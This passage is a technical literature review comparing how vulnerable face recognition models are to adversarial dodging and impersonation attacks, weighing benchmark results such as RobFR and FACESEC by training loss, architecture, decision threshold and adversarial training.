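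In attacks on the distance systems, $t$ is the target person's template. Rozsa and colleagues attacked the classifier in two ways. One moved the softmax output towards a vector with a one for the target person and zeros for everyone else. The other moved the embedding towards the template, as in the attacks on the distance systems, and stopped once the classifier ranked the target person first.

### Results, and how visible the changes were

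Success rates alone could not say much here, since nearly every attack worked. Rozsa and colleagues therefore also measured how visible the changes were, with a score from Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. The perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) first aligns the altered image with the original, because a slight shift or rotation can produce a large $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance that a person would not notice. It then computes the structural similarity index, a standard measure of image quality:

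$$\mathrm{PASS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} L_n\,C_n\,S_n$$

The three factors compare the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images in a small window around pixel $n$. The sum averages their product over all $m$ pixels, which gives identical images a score of 1.

The table gives the results for the six outsiders, with PASS averaged over them.

| System attacked | What the attack steered | Success | Mean PASS |
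|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Softmax output | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| Classifier | Embedding | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance | Embedding | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance | Embedding | 100% | 0.992 |

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems built on embeddings are easier to attack than the classifier, and that the one using cosine distance is the easiest. They call this unfortunate because that system was also the more accurate one, and biometrics engineers generally prefer cosine distance. Attackers who appeared in the training data did no better or worse overall than those who did not.

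The differences in PASS are small. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly halves from the top row to the bottom, from 0.017 to 0.008, but the choice of attacker matters about as much, because some faces are closer to everyone else's. Ewan McGregor's photograph averaged 0.9925 under the softmax attack, the lowest-scoring row, while Naomi Watts's averaged 0.9891 against the cosine system. There is no agreed score below which people notice a change. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult expected the cut-off to vary with the network and the dataset, and used 0.99 to filter altered ImageNet pictures. If that figure held for faces, the average attack on the distance systems would just pass and the average attack on the classifier would just fail, but neither study tested it on faces.

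The difference between any two rows is statistically significant (p < 0.00001) because the experiment used more than 2,600 target people. The tests don't establish that the result holds for other attackers or networks, since the experiment used only twelve hand-picked attacker photographs and one network. Rozsa and colleagues assume that it would carry over to other architectures. They could not attack the version of VGG Face that adds a triplet-loss projection to the embedding, because its developers had not released the projection.

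### How far the threshold drives the result

As the published algorithm is written, the attacks in the last three rows of the table differ only in the test that stops them. They start from the same photograph, aim at the same template and take the same steps, because LOTS follows the Euclidean gradient even against the cosine system. All three therefore produce the same sequence of altered images. On average, the image passes the cosine test first, then the Euclidean test, and then the classifier's.

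Whether the classifier or the embedding is easier to attack depends on where the thresholds are. With a lower distance threshold, the attack would have to move the image further along the path. If the threshold were below the distance at which the classifier changes its answer, the classifier would become the easier target. Rozsa and colleagues found that these systems' embeddings were easier to attack at a false accept rate of 0.001, the only rate they tested.

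A false accept rate of 0.001 is fairly lenient when there are 2,622 templates. Each photograph from the dataset is compared with 2,621 wrong templates, so it matches about 2.6 wrong people on average even without an attack. The classifier names exactly one person for each image, so a stranger passes for one person in 2,622, equivalent to a false accept rate of about 0.0004. The distance systems would need a rate about 2.6 times lower than 0.001 to be as strict with strangers as the classifier. An operator who wants one false accept in a million would set the rate 1,000 times lower than 0.001. Rozsa and colleagues expected LOTS to succeed at lower rates too, but left open whether people would then notice the changes.

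The few failed attacks on the classifier do not show much general resistance either. Each attacker failed on 41 to 45 people, mostly the same ones for every attacker. Against the distance systems, the attack always reached these people's templates. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the classifier has trouble recognising these people at all. If so, that would explain the failed attacks, and it would also inconvenience the people themselves.

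The gap between the two distance systems may arise because a Euclidean match requires the embedding to have roughly the right length as well as the right direction, while cosine distance ignores length. Later face models rescale every embedding to length one, which makes the two tests equivalent, so this finding probably has little relevance to them.

A related experiment on an object classifier supports the view that the threshold matters more than the embedding. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) attacked GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, once with its normal softmax output and once with OpenMax instead. They tried to make the network assign each of eight photographs to each of the 999 wrong classes. OpenMax compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class and can label the image "unknown". It resembles a system that compares a face with templates,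 except that the target class must still rank first for an attack to succeed.

When LOTS steered the logits towards the class averages, it succeeded 96.9% to 100% of the time against softmax and 97.2% to 100% against OpenMax, and each photograph's mean PASS values for the two systems agreed to within 0.001. OpenMax, which compares an image with stored averages, was no easier to attack than softmax when both had to rank the target first. This is limited evidence, since the experiment covered only eight photographs and one network and used logits rather than an embedding. However, it comes closest to repeating the face experiment without the threshold.

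In the same experiment, LOTS also steered towards an artificial target, with a logit of 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other. This attack still reached nearly every class under softmax, but its success rate under OpenMax fell to between 64.5% and 91.0%. Testing only this attack would have suggested that OpenMax was considerably more robust.

### Open-set and closed-set face systems

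The FACESEC benchmark is the broadest comparison of the two kinds of system. Tong and colleagues tested five face models: VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers. They varied four things about the attack. The change could be a faint PGD perturbation of at most 8 levels, or a change of any size confined to an eyeglass frame, to stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or to a face mask. The attacker could know the model's architecture, its training data, both or neither. The attacker could try to dodge recognition or impersonate someone else, and could compute a separate change for each face or one change for a whole batch.

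For the open-set tests, Tong and colleagues used the published models with a cosine threshold at a false accept rate of 0.001, on 100 pairs of frontal photographs from LFW. For the closed-set tests, they started from the same models, added a layer to classify 100 people and trained on 150 photographs of each person.

With full knowledge and a separate change for each face, there was little left to compare. PGD dodging succeeded on every photograph against all five open-set systems and on 94% to 100% against the closed-set ones. The difference appeared only when the attacker had a harder task. For a shared change $\delta$, the attack on an open-set system solves

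$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \min_i\ d\big(f(x_i + \delta),\ f(x_i^r)\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. At each step it works on the face in the batch that is currently hardest to fool. The table gives dodging success rates in per cent when 20 faces share one change. In each pair, the closed-set figure comes first and the open-set figure second.

| Model | PGD | Eyeglass frame | Stickers | Face mask |
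|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15 / 53 | 23 / 100 | 9 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| FaceNet | 21 / 2 | 62 / 100 | 61 / 90 | 91 / 98 |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 8 / 46 | 8 / 67 | 0 / 99 | 67 / 92 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 5 / 47 | 7 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 72 / 94 |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3 / 41 | 2 / 65 | 0 / 97 | 67 / 100 |

The open-set system did worse in 18 of the 20 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The two exceptions look odd, and either could be a failed optimisation or a mistake in the table. The sticker attack on the 50-layer ArcFace model succeeded every time with batches of ten but never with batches of twenty. PGD's success rate on open-set FaceNet fell from 100% on single faces to 2% with batches of five.

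Tong and colleagues also tested attackers who know neither the architecture nor the training data and must compute the change on substitute models. They report that open-set systems are again more vulnerable to nearly every kind of change, but the changes that affected them more were glasses, stickers and masks, which a person can see. Open-set systems were less vulnerable to PGD, the attack most relevant to adversarial examples in the usual sense. PGD dodging succeeded 40% of the time against closed-set VGGFace and 26% against the open-set version. For FaceNet, the figures were 83% and 55%.

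Several things besides the embedding could produce these gaps. The closed-set tests used photographs from VGGFace2, while the open-set tests used LFW. The closed-set models also had extra training on the 100 people they were tested on. Telling 100 people apart is easy for such a network, so an attack may have to change the output a lot before another of the 100 outranks the correct person. An open-set dodging attack only has to push the distance past the threshold. Tong and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, so any genuine pair that the threshold already rejected would count too. With only 100 photographs or pairs per test, differences of a few points mean nothing, but most of the gaps in the table are much larger.

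FACESEC therefore does not confirm the LOTS result. Rozsa and colleagues tested impersonation, which is easier with a loose threshold, while the open-set and closed-set figures above are for dodging, which is easier with a strict one. Changing the threshold to weaken one finding would strengthen the other. Neither group reports how its comparison changes with the threshold, and that would be the most useful experiment to add.

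### What the attacker gains from knowing the architecture

Tong and colleagues' other main finding is that an attacker gains more from knowing a model's architecture than from knowing its training data. They tested this by computing attacks on substitute models. An attacker who knew only the training data used a combination of the other four architectures, trained on that data. An attacker who knew only the architecture trained it on different photographs of the same 100 people.

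In closed-set dodging with PGD, attackers who knew the data succeeded against VGGFace 51% of the time, while those who knew the architecture succeeded 93% of the time. For stickers on FaceNet, the success rates were 1% and 92%. The 50-layer ArcFace model was an exception in PGD dodging, with 90% for the data and 81% for the architecture. In PGD impersonation of a chosen person, knowing the architecture worked better against all five models, with the largest difference for FaceNet (100%, compared with 32% for the data).

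The closed-set test may overstate how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. Each closed-set model started from the weights of a published face model. If the substitutes started from the same weights, as the description of the set-up suggests, the attacker knew the target's initial weights as well as its architecture. The open-set tests are more convincing. Adversarial examples computed on a FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 fooled a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace 94% of the time, whereas examples transferred between ArcFace models of different depths, trained on the same data, worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that knowing the architecture helps an attacker against FaceNet, but it covers only one pair of training sets.

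### Attacks on the classification output and on the embedding

A third line of work compares the effects of attacking different outputs of the same face recognition system. Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020), in *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that attacks on deep representations (embeddings) are much more dangerous to such a system than attacks on its classification output.

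The experiments tested two versions of a 50-layer ResNet, one trained normally and one also trained on low-resolution faces. The attacked images were 1,000 photographs reduced to 16, 24, 64 or 256 pixels on the shorter side and then enlarged to the network's input size. Several attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, targeted the classifier's scores. The attack on deep representations instead minimised the squared distance between the altered image's embedding and that of a guide image, with a cap on the change to each pixel. It stopped when a search of the stored templates returned the wrong person.

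With enough iterations, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled both classifiers on every image at all four resolutions. Massoli and colleagues then gave the same altered images to a system that matches each image to the nearest of 8,631 templates. The system returned the false identity for only 2.3% to 9.3% of them. The best of the other classification attacks produced the false identity for 44.8% of images, and the attack on deep representations did considerably better than any classification attack.

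These results reflect differences between the attacks more than differences between the systems. Carlini-Wagner minimises the change needed to fool the classifier, so it leaves the image barely on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary and does not specifically move the embedding close to the false identity's template. The attack on deep representations uses a template search to decide when to stop, and Massoli and colleagues also scored it with a template search, so its better result is unsurprising. Testing whether the classifier or the embedding is more fragile would require attacking each through its own output and comparing the size of the changes, as Rozsa and colleagues did.

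*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study from the same group, found the same pattern in face verification. It used a cosine threshold at which false accepts and false rejects were equally common. A targeted attack on embeddings, capped at 5 levels per pixel, raised the share of different-person pairs accepted as a match from 4.0% to 92.8%. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier raised it only from 8.0% to 9.3%. The result for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack is hard to interpret because 50.5% of its pairs already matched before the attack, far too many for that threshold. Most of the faces that the classifier misidentified after a Carlini-Wagner attack still matched a genuine photograph of the same person. Only 17.1% of those pairs fell below the threshold after the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, compared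 with 4.0% before it.

Testing a face system with a classifier attack can make its embedding look much safer than it is. A low success rate can also come from a model that barely works. In the 2020 study, the targeted attack on deep representations almost never succeeded against the normally trained network at 16 pixels, while an untargeted version easily reached 100%. Massoli and colleagues explain that this network produces no meaningful embeddings at such a low resolution, so the targeted attack had few useful targets.

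A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition of any of these comparisons. The closest work is *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), which applies LOTS to ImageNet classifiers and to face models trained with AdaFace, a newer margin-based loss, and uses the pixels that change most to map which parts of an image each network relies on. *FAME* does not use LOTS to compare robustness, but it shows that LOTS works on current networks of both kinds, so repeating the VGG Face comparison at several thresholds should not be difficult.

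## Face models with the same backbone and different training losses

To isolate the effect of training loss on robustness, an experimenter has to train the same architecture several times, change only the loss, and attack every copy in the same way. The RobFR benchmark, which Yang and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2021, is the closest to this experiment.

### How RobFR measures robustness

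The benchmark covers 15 networks trained without any defence. Four are public models: FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Yang and colleagues trained the other eleven on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Six of these vary the architecture, from lightweight designs such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet up to ResNet50. The remaining five use IResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, and differ in training loss.

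The main tests use LFW, with dodging attacks on its 3,000 same-person pairs and impersonation attacks on its 3,000 different-person pairs. The attacks alter the aligned 112-by-112-pixel crop, which each network rescales to its own input size. Yang and colleagues ran four white-box attacks: FGSM, BIM, the momentum method and Carlini-Wagner. BIM and the momentum method took 20 steps and Carlini-Wagner took 100. They ran the first three attacks under both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and Carlini-Wagner only under $\ell_2$, for a total of seven combinations of attack and norm.

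To find a pair's minimum perturbation, the search raises the budget until the attack succeeds, then narrows it with ten rounds of binary search. Success rates at a fixed budget would have saturated. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) attacked FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace models with full access to each. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.2% of pairs, regardless of the model's training loss.

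### Five losses on one network

For each of the five IResNet50 networks, the table gives the median minimum perturbation under BIM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget (in pixel levels out of 255), the accuracy on LFW, and the threshold converted to an angle.

| Loss | LFW accuracy | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% | 70° | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 69° | 1.50 | 1.25 |
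| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 63° | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 77° | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 74° | 1.72 | 1.25 |

All five models are very fragile. On at least half of the pairs, either attack succeeds with a change of less than two levels per pixel value. None of the losses produces a model that comes close to resisting a budget of 8 levels, the usual test for object classifiers.

The network trained with plain softmax, the loss of an ordinary classifier, is the hardest to attack by impersonation in all seven combinations of attack and norm. Compared with softmax, the four margin losses reduce the change needed for impersonation by 11% to 35%. For dodging, ArcFace and CosFace raise the change needed by 4% and 7%, while SphereFace and AM-Softmax lower it. These figures support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that more discriminative features do not substantially improve robustness.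 They give little support to the CosFace paper's claim that a margin makes small perturbations less likely to flip a decision.

ArcFace's gain against dodging is much smaller than Deng and colleagues' angle statistics would suggest. The tighter clusters in those statistics implied that a dodger has to cover a 28% larger angle at a fixed threshold, and ArcFace's threshold here is looser than softmax's, which should have added to the gain. One possible explanation is that the margin also made the embedding more sensitive to pixel changes. But the two experiments differ in several ways. In particular, Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with softmax on normalised vectors, while Yang and colleagues' softmax formula has no normalisation.

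This table does not support a ranking of the losses, because the lowest dodging figure is for AM-Softmax and the highest is for CosFace, which are two names for the same loss. The two networks also share a backbone and a training set, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps the size of the margin, the scale or how training went. The AM-Softmax network is less accurate, with about 48 errors on the 6,000 LFW pairs compared with about 18 for the CosFace network, so it may just be a poorer network.

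For dodging, the gap between the best and worst of the five losses is no wider than the gap between two networks trained with the same loss. For impersonation, softmax leads the next best losses by 0.16 levels, and those two networks differ by 0.17. With only one training run per loss, we can't tell whether softmax would keep its lead if all five were trained again.

An earlier study, *Facial Attributes* (2018), tested networks that each judge one attribute of a face, such as whether the person is smiling. Networks trained with softmax loss were more vulnerable than those trained with Euclidean loss, which penalises the squared difference between the output and the correct value. The two groups were about equally accurate, with an error rate of 9.30% for softmax and slightly less for Euclidean loss (p ≈ 0.09). The result shows that the loss can matter for a face network, but it is weak evidence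 about verification, because these networks make yes-or-no decisions without a distance threshold and neither loss uses an angular margin.

### How far the thresholds explain the ranking

RobFR gives each network the threshold at which it is most accurate, so the five networks in the table differ in strictness as well as in loss. The order from strictest to loosest threshold is AM-Softmax, SphereFace, softmax, ArcFace, CosFace, which is also the order from easiest to hardest to dodge.

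A looser threshold should make impersonation easier, and among four of the networks it mostly does. CosFace has the loosest threshold of the four and is the easiest to fool. Softmax and SphereFace have the strictest thresholds, and softmax is the hardest to fool. Based on its threshold, SphereFace should be slightly harder to fool than softmax, but it is easier, at the same level as ArcFace.

AM-Softmax breaks the pattern. It is the easiest of the five models to impersonate, even though its threshold is the strictest and should make it the hardest. If unrelated faces lie 90 degrees apart, an impersonator has to turn its embedding by 27 degrees. The median attack does this with 0.92 levels, so the embedding turns about 30 degrees per level, compared with about 14 for the softmax network.

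This may be because the AM-Softmax network places unrelated faces closer together, which is a simpler explanation than an embedding that turns twice as easily. If its embedding turned at the softmax network's rate, an average separation of about 76 degrees would be enough to produce the measured 0.92 levels. The published medians are not enough to confirm the closer spacing, because they don't include the angles between clean photographs. However, the dodging results make the other explanation less likely. If two photographs of one person are about 39 degrees apart, as estimated from Deng and colleagues' data, dodging turns the AM-Softmax embedding by about 17 degrees per level and the softmax embedding by about 19.

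The thresholds also depend on how each network arranges its embeddings, since the most accurate threshold has to fall between the distances for same-person pairs and those for different-person pairs. A network with a wider threshold may also place photographs of one person farther apart, in which case dodging attacks on it would be no harder despite the wider threshold. Setting all five thresholds to the same false accept rate would be a fairer test, because it would at least compare systems that are equally likely to accept a stranger.

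### Whether architecture matters more than loss

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects robustness more than the loss does, and that larger networks resist attacks better. Testing this requires networks with different architectures and the same loss, but it is not entirely clear which networks those are. The 2020 text describes the six networks that vary the architecture as trained with softmax. However, Li and Shao use networks with four of the same architectures and say that all four were trained with the CosFace loss (also called large margin cosine loss, or LMCL). The six networks' thresholds also suggest CosFace, since they lie between 77 and 81 degrees, close to the 77 degrees of the IResNet50 trained with CosFace and well above the 70 degrees of the one trained with softmax.

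If the six did use the CosFace loss, they form a group of eight with the public CosFace model and the IResNet50 trained with CosFace. The table gives the same BIM results for all eight.

| Network | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere20 (public CosFace model) | 76° | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77° | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 77° | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| IResNet50 | 77° | 1.78 | 1.09 |
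| MobileFaceNet | 78° | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | 79° | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 79° | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MobileNet | 81° | 1.22 | 0.83 |

The dodging figures range from 1.17 to 1.78 across these architectures and from 1.41 to 1.78 across the five losses, so architecture has the larger effect. The impersonation figures range from 0.77 to 1.09 across the architectures and from 0.92 to 1.41 across the losses, so the loss has the larger effect. On these figures, Yang and colleagues' claim that architecture has the larger effect holds for dodging but not for impersonation.

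The claim's failure for impersonation depends on one network, the one trained with AM-Softmax. Without it, the impersonation figures for the remaining losses range from 1.09 to 1.41, a spread of 0.32 levels, the same as for the architectures. The result also depends on whether the six networks' training losses are labelled correctly. If those networks were in fact trained with softmax, the right group for comparing architectures would be those six and the softmax IResNet50. The impersonation figures would then range from 0.77 to 1.41 across architectures, and the claim would hold for both attacks.

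Comparing networks with nearly equal thresholds avoids some of these problems. ResNet50 and ShuffleNetV1 have thresholds of 1.618 and 1.619, the same training photographs and, on either account of the labels, the same loss. Dodging takes 24% more change against ResNet50 than against ShuffleNetV1, and impersonation takes 36% more. A difference in threshold could not explain both increases, because a looser or stricter threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. IResNet50 has a similar advantage over ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 at a threshold of 77 degrees, with dodging taking 45% to 52% more change and impersonation 20% to 30% more.

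Among the losses, softmax and SphereFace have the closest thresholds, about a degree apart. Dodging attacks require 11% more change to the image against the softmax network than against the SphereFace one, and impersonation attacks require 13% more. So at matched thresholds, the evidence supports Yang and colleagues' view more than the raw ranges do, at least for the choice between a lightweight network and a large one.

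It is less clear that size itself is the cause, because each architecture was trained once and networks of different designs may respond differently to the same training settings. *MIMIR* (2023) reviews an example of how this can mislead comparisons of object classifiers. Early comparisons found transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, more robust than convolutional networks under PGD. Later work found that convolutional networks could be as robust with suitable training settings.

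Yang and colleagues also contrast their results with ImageNet, where more accurate classifiers tend to be less robust. They see no such trade-off among face models, but LFW is poorly suited to detecting one because all 15 networks score between 98.2% and 99.7% on it. They report similar overall conclusions on three other face datasets, YouTube Faces (video frames), CFP-FP (frontal views paired with profiles) and MegaFace. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to LFW's photographs, but these tests use the same networks, so they don't address the differences between training runs.

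In the FACESEC benchmark, Tong and colleagues report that ArcFace tends to be more robust than the other systems they tested. But their ArcFace, FaceNet and VGGFace networks differ in architecture as well as loss, so the advantage can't be attributed to the margin in ArcFace's loss.

### Impersonation and dodging

Impersonation needs a smaller change than dodging on every undefended network except FaceNet, and this holds for all seven combinations of attack and norm, not only with BIM. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder attack, which fits transfer attacks better because they usually succeed less often at impersonation than at dodging.

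The loose thresholds probably explain most of the white-box pattern, but the benchmark does not give the clean distances needed to check this. *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, does give them. Mahmoudifar attacked a ready-made verification system that uses InceptionResnetV1, the same architecture as the FaceNet model in RobFR. The test photographs came from VGGFace2, a large face dataset, and showed 76 people whose photographs were not used to set the threshold.

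The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.227, an angle of about 77 degrees, chosen so that false accepts and false rejects were equally common. On clean photographs, the system was right on 91.7% of 3,789 pairs. Mahmoudifar then selected 400 pairs that the system had judged correctly, half showing the same person and half showing different people, and altered one photograph in each pair with FGSM or PGD. The thesis gives budgets on a scale from −1 to 1, so its largest, 0.010, is only about 1.3 pixel levels. The table shows the PGD success rates, with budgets converted to pixel levels.

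| Budget in pixel levels | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 1.28 | 49.5% | 82.5% |

FGSM was weaker, but it also succeeded less often at dodging (39.5%) than at impersonation (72.0%) at the largest budget. The PGD results suggest that half of the dodging attacks succeed at about 1.3 levels and half of the impersonation attacks at about 0.7, so dodging takes about 1.8 times as much change.

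The clean similarities predict almost the same ratio. Across the 400 pairs, the average cosine was 0.607 for photographs of the same person and −0.009 for photographs of different people, or angles of about 53 and 91 degrees. The threshold is at 77 degrees, so a dodger has to turn the embedding by about 24 degrees and an impersonator by about 14, a ratio of 1.8. This agreement is closer than one should expect from a rough calculation that uses averages and assumes the embedding turns equally easily in both directions. Still, in this system, the position of the threshold is enough to explain why impersonation is easier.

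FaceNet in RobFR has the same architecture but gives the opposite result, with 1.17 levels for dodging and 1.31 for impersonation. Its threshold is about 65 degrees, 12 degrees stricter than in Mahmoudifar's system. A change of threshold would produce this difference, but the comparison is not controlled because the weights and test photographs may also differ.

Mahmoudifar's threshold accepted 8.3% of the clean different-person pairs in the test set, which is very lenient for a security system. A stricter threshold would shrink or reverse the gap between the two attacks. The PGD attack was also fairly light, with seven steps of one seventh of the budget each, so a longer attack might well succeed with smaller changes.

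In the thesis, Mahmoudifar also tried processing the images before comparing them. JPEG compression worked best, raising accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 34.0% to 59.3%, while accuracy on the clean pairs fell only from 100% to 99.5%. The attacks did not account for the compression, as Mahmoudifar acknowledges, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

### Triplet loss against classification losses

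None of the five IResNet50 networks was trained with the triplet loss, the clearest alternative to training a face model as a classifier. FaceNet is the only RobFR model labelled as trained with that loss, but it has a different architecture and the label is uncertain. The original FaceNet model and its training data are not public, according to *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg*, a documentation page from the Swiss research institute Idiap. Idiap recommends a substitute by Sandberg, a programmer, that scores 99.2% on LFW, the same accuracy that Yang and colleagues list for FaceNet.

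The matching figure suggests, but is far from proving, that RobFR used one of Sandberg's models. *Training using the VGGFace2 dataset* (Sandberg, 2018) describes training a later version with softmax loss. The weights in Mahmoudifar's system are almost certainly from that version, since the software library's page on PyPI, an index of Python packages, lists VGGFace2 weights dated eight days before Sandberg's description. A "FaceNet" in a robustness study may therefore be a network trained with softmax loss, so its results are weak evidence about triplet training.

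Mchechesi (2023) trained four architectures (SENet, ResNet-50, MobileNet and VGG16) with four losses each for a master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand, *Metric Learning Versus Classification for Facial Recognition Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*. Cross-entropy and ArcFace are the classification losses, while triplet loss and contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images, are the metric-learning losses. The training photographs came from CASIA-WebFace and the test photographs from LFW. The classification networks identify a person through a class layer, while the metric networks use a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest stored embeddings.

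Mchechesi attacked all 16 networks with six methods and concluded that metric learning is more robust than classification training. The main evidence comes from medium perturbation budgets. PGD at 8 levels and FGSM at 19 levels each fooled all eight classification networks and none of the eight metric networks.

The results at smaller budgets undermine this conclusion. PGD fooled all 16 networks at 4 levels. A budget of 8 levels permits every change that a budget of 4 permits, so a metric network that fails at 4 cannot be robust at 8. PGD fooled none of the networks at 77 levels, and FGSM fooled none at 190, a change large enough to wipe out most of a photograph. Mchechesi concludes that small perturbations fool models better than large ones. A fault in the attack or the scoring is a far more likely explanation, and it would affect the budgets at which the two kinds of loss appear to differ.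 A randomised version of PGD fooled every network at a single level, which agrees with the fragility reported in RobFR and shows no advantage for either kind of loss.

The measurements are also too coarse to rank the losses. Each attack used 50 images, and the dissertation reports a network's average confidence and whether the attack fooled it, but not the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Under FGSM at 1.8 levels, ResNet-50's confidence in the wrong answer averaged 33.9% with triplet loss and 36.0% with cross-entropy. Under Carlini-Wagner, the order reversed, with 57.4% for triplet loss and 57.1% for cross-entropy.

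Clean accuracy differed far more than this. ResNet-50 identified 99.96% of faces when trained with triplet loss and 91.02% with cross-entropy, so the comparison is partly between a good recogniser and a mediocre one. The dissertation's results for defended networks also raise doubt, because every entry is identical for FGSM and randomised FGSM, which is unlikely for two different attacks.

In the angle statistics of Deng and colleagues, triplet loss grouped one person's photographs about as tightly as ArcFace did on the same ResNet-50, but separated different people less well. If both networks were equally sensitive to pixel changes, a sound experiment might find that, at the same threshold, dodging is about as hard against the triplet network as against the ArcFace network, and impersonation is easier. This untested prediction is the reverse of Mchechesi's conclusion, at least for impersonation.

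### Newer losses and transformers

Since RobFR, losses such as MagFace, CurricularFace and AdaFace have replaced the fixed margin with one that adapts during training. No published study appears to have measured the minimum perturbations of models trained with these losses on the same backbone as the older losses.

The networks for such a study exist. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) retrained a 100-layer ResNet with each of these three losses and with SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. All six runs used the same training set, a batch size of 256 and 20 passes through the data. The paper compares the networks' accuracy on clean photographs. It also reports that AdaFace's original training recipe includes colour changes, random cropping and low-resolution images, while the other five only flip images horizontally. Attacking the original public models would therefore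 be a poor substitute, because a difference in robustness could come from these extra image changes rather than the loss.

*OODFace* (2024) includes AdaFace, but it tests natural variation, such as ageing and accessories, rather than attacks. AdaFace was the most accurate of the open-source models on all ten kinds of variation. Among the IResNet50 networks, CosFace and ArcFace tied for first place with 97.17%. These results evidently don't carry over to adversarial examples, because in RobFR, models trained with CosFace or ArcFace were easier to fool with impersonation attacks than those trained with softmax.

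The strongest claim in favour of ArcFace comes from *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), which reports that most models trained with the ArcFace loss resisted electromagnetic interference completely, and attributes their resistance to that loss. Evasion succeeded against VGG-Face 96% of the time at a false accept rate of 5%. A transformer from the general-purpose DINOv3 family was the most susceptible, measured by how often the system rejected genuine pairs.

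But GhostFaceNet, which also uses the ArcFace loss, was vulnerable. The paper attributes this to a likely difference in learning capacity, so architecture is at least as plausible an explanation as the loss. The result can't be compared with RobFR's medians, because the backbones were not matched and this kind of interference does not search for the smallest harmful change. The DINOv3 result is also a weak test of transformers, because that model differs from the others in its training images and loss as well.

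## Adversarial training, and face recognition losses applied to object classifiers

None of the losses in those comparisons made a face model hard to fool. Adversarial training goes after the weakness directly. At each training step, it computes an attack on the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

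$$\min_{\omega, W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ L\big(p(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the weights of the layers that compute the features, $W$ for the class weights, $p$ for the network's class probabilities and $L$ for cross-entropy. The inner maximisation finds the change to each image, within the budget $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation lowers the loss on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD training approximates the solution with a few steps of PGD. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, because each attack step takes about as much as an ordinary training step.

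PGD training uses only altered images. TRADES, a later method, keeps the clean image in the loss and minimises

$$L\big(p(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(p(x^*),\, p(x)\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean image. The second penalises differences between the model's answers on the clean image and the altered image $x^*$, which the training attack chooses to make this term as large as possible. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model more robust but reduces its clean accuracy.

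### Face models trained against attacks

Yang and colleagues applied both methods to face recognition. They trained networks with a class layer on CASIA-WebFace, using a perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels and nine attack steps of one level each. They also combined PGD training with four margin losses and tested three defences that only process the image before it reaches an ordinary network. The table gives median minimum perturbations in pixel levels, with the undefended softmax network for comparison. The Carlini-Wagner figures use the normalised $\ell_2$ norm.

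| Defence | LFW accuracy | BIM $\ell_\infty$, dodging | BIM $\ell_\infty$, impersonation | Carlini-Wagner, dodging | Carlini-Wagner, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
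| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| PGD training, SphereFace | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| PGD training, AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
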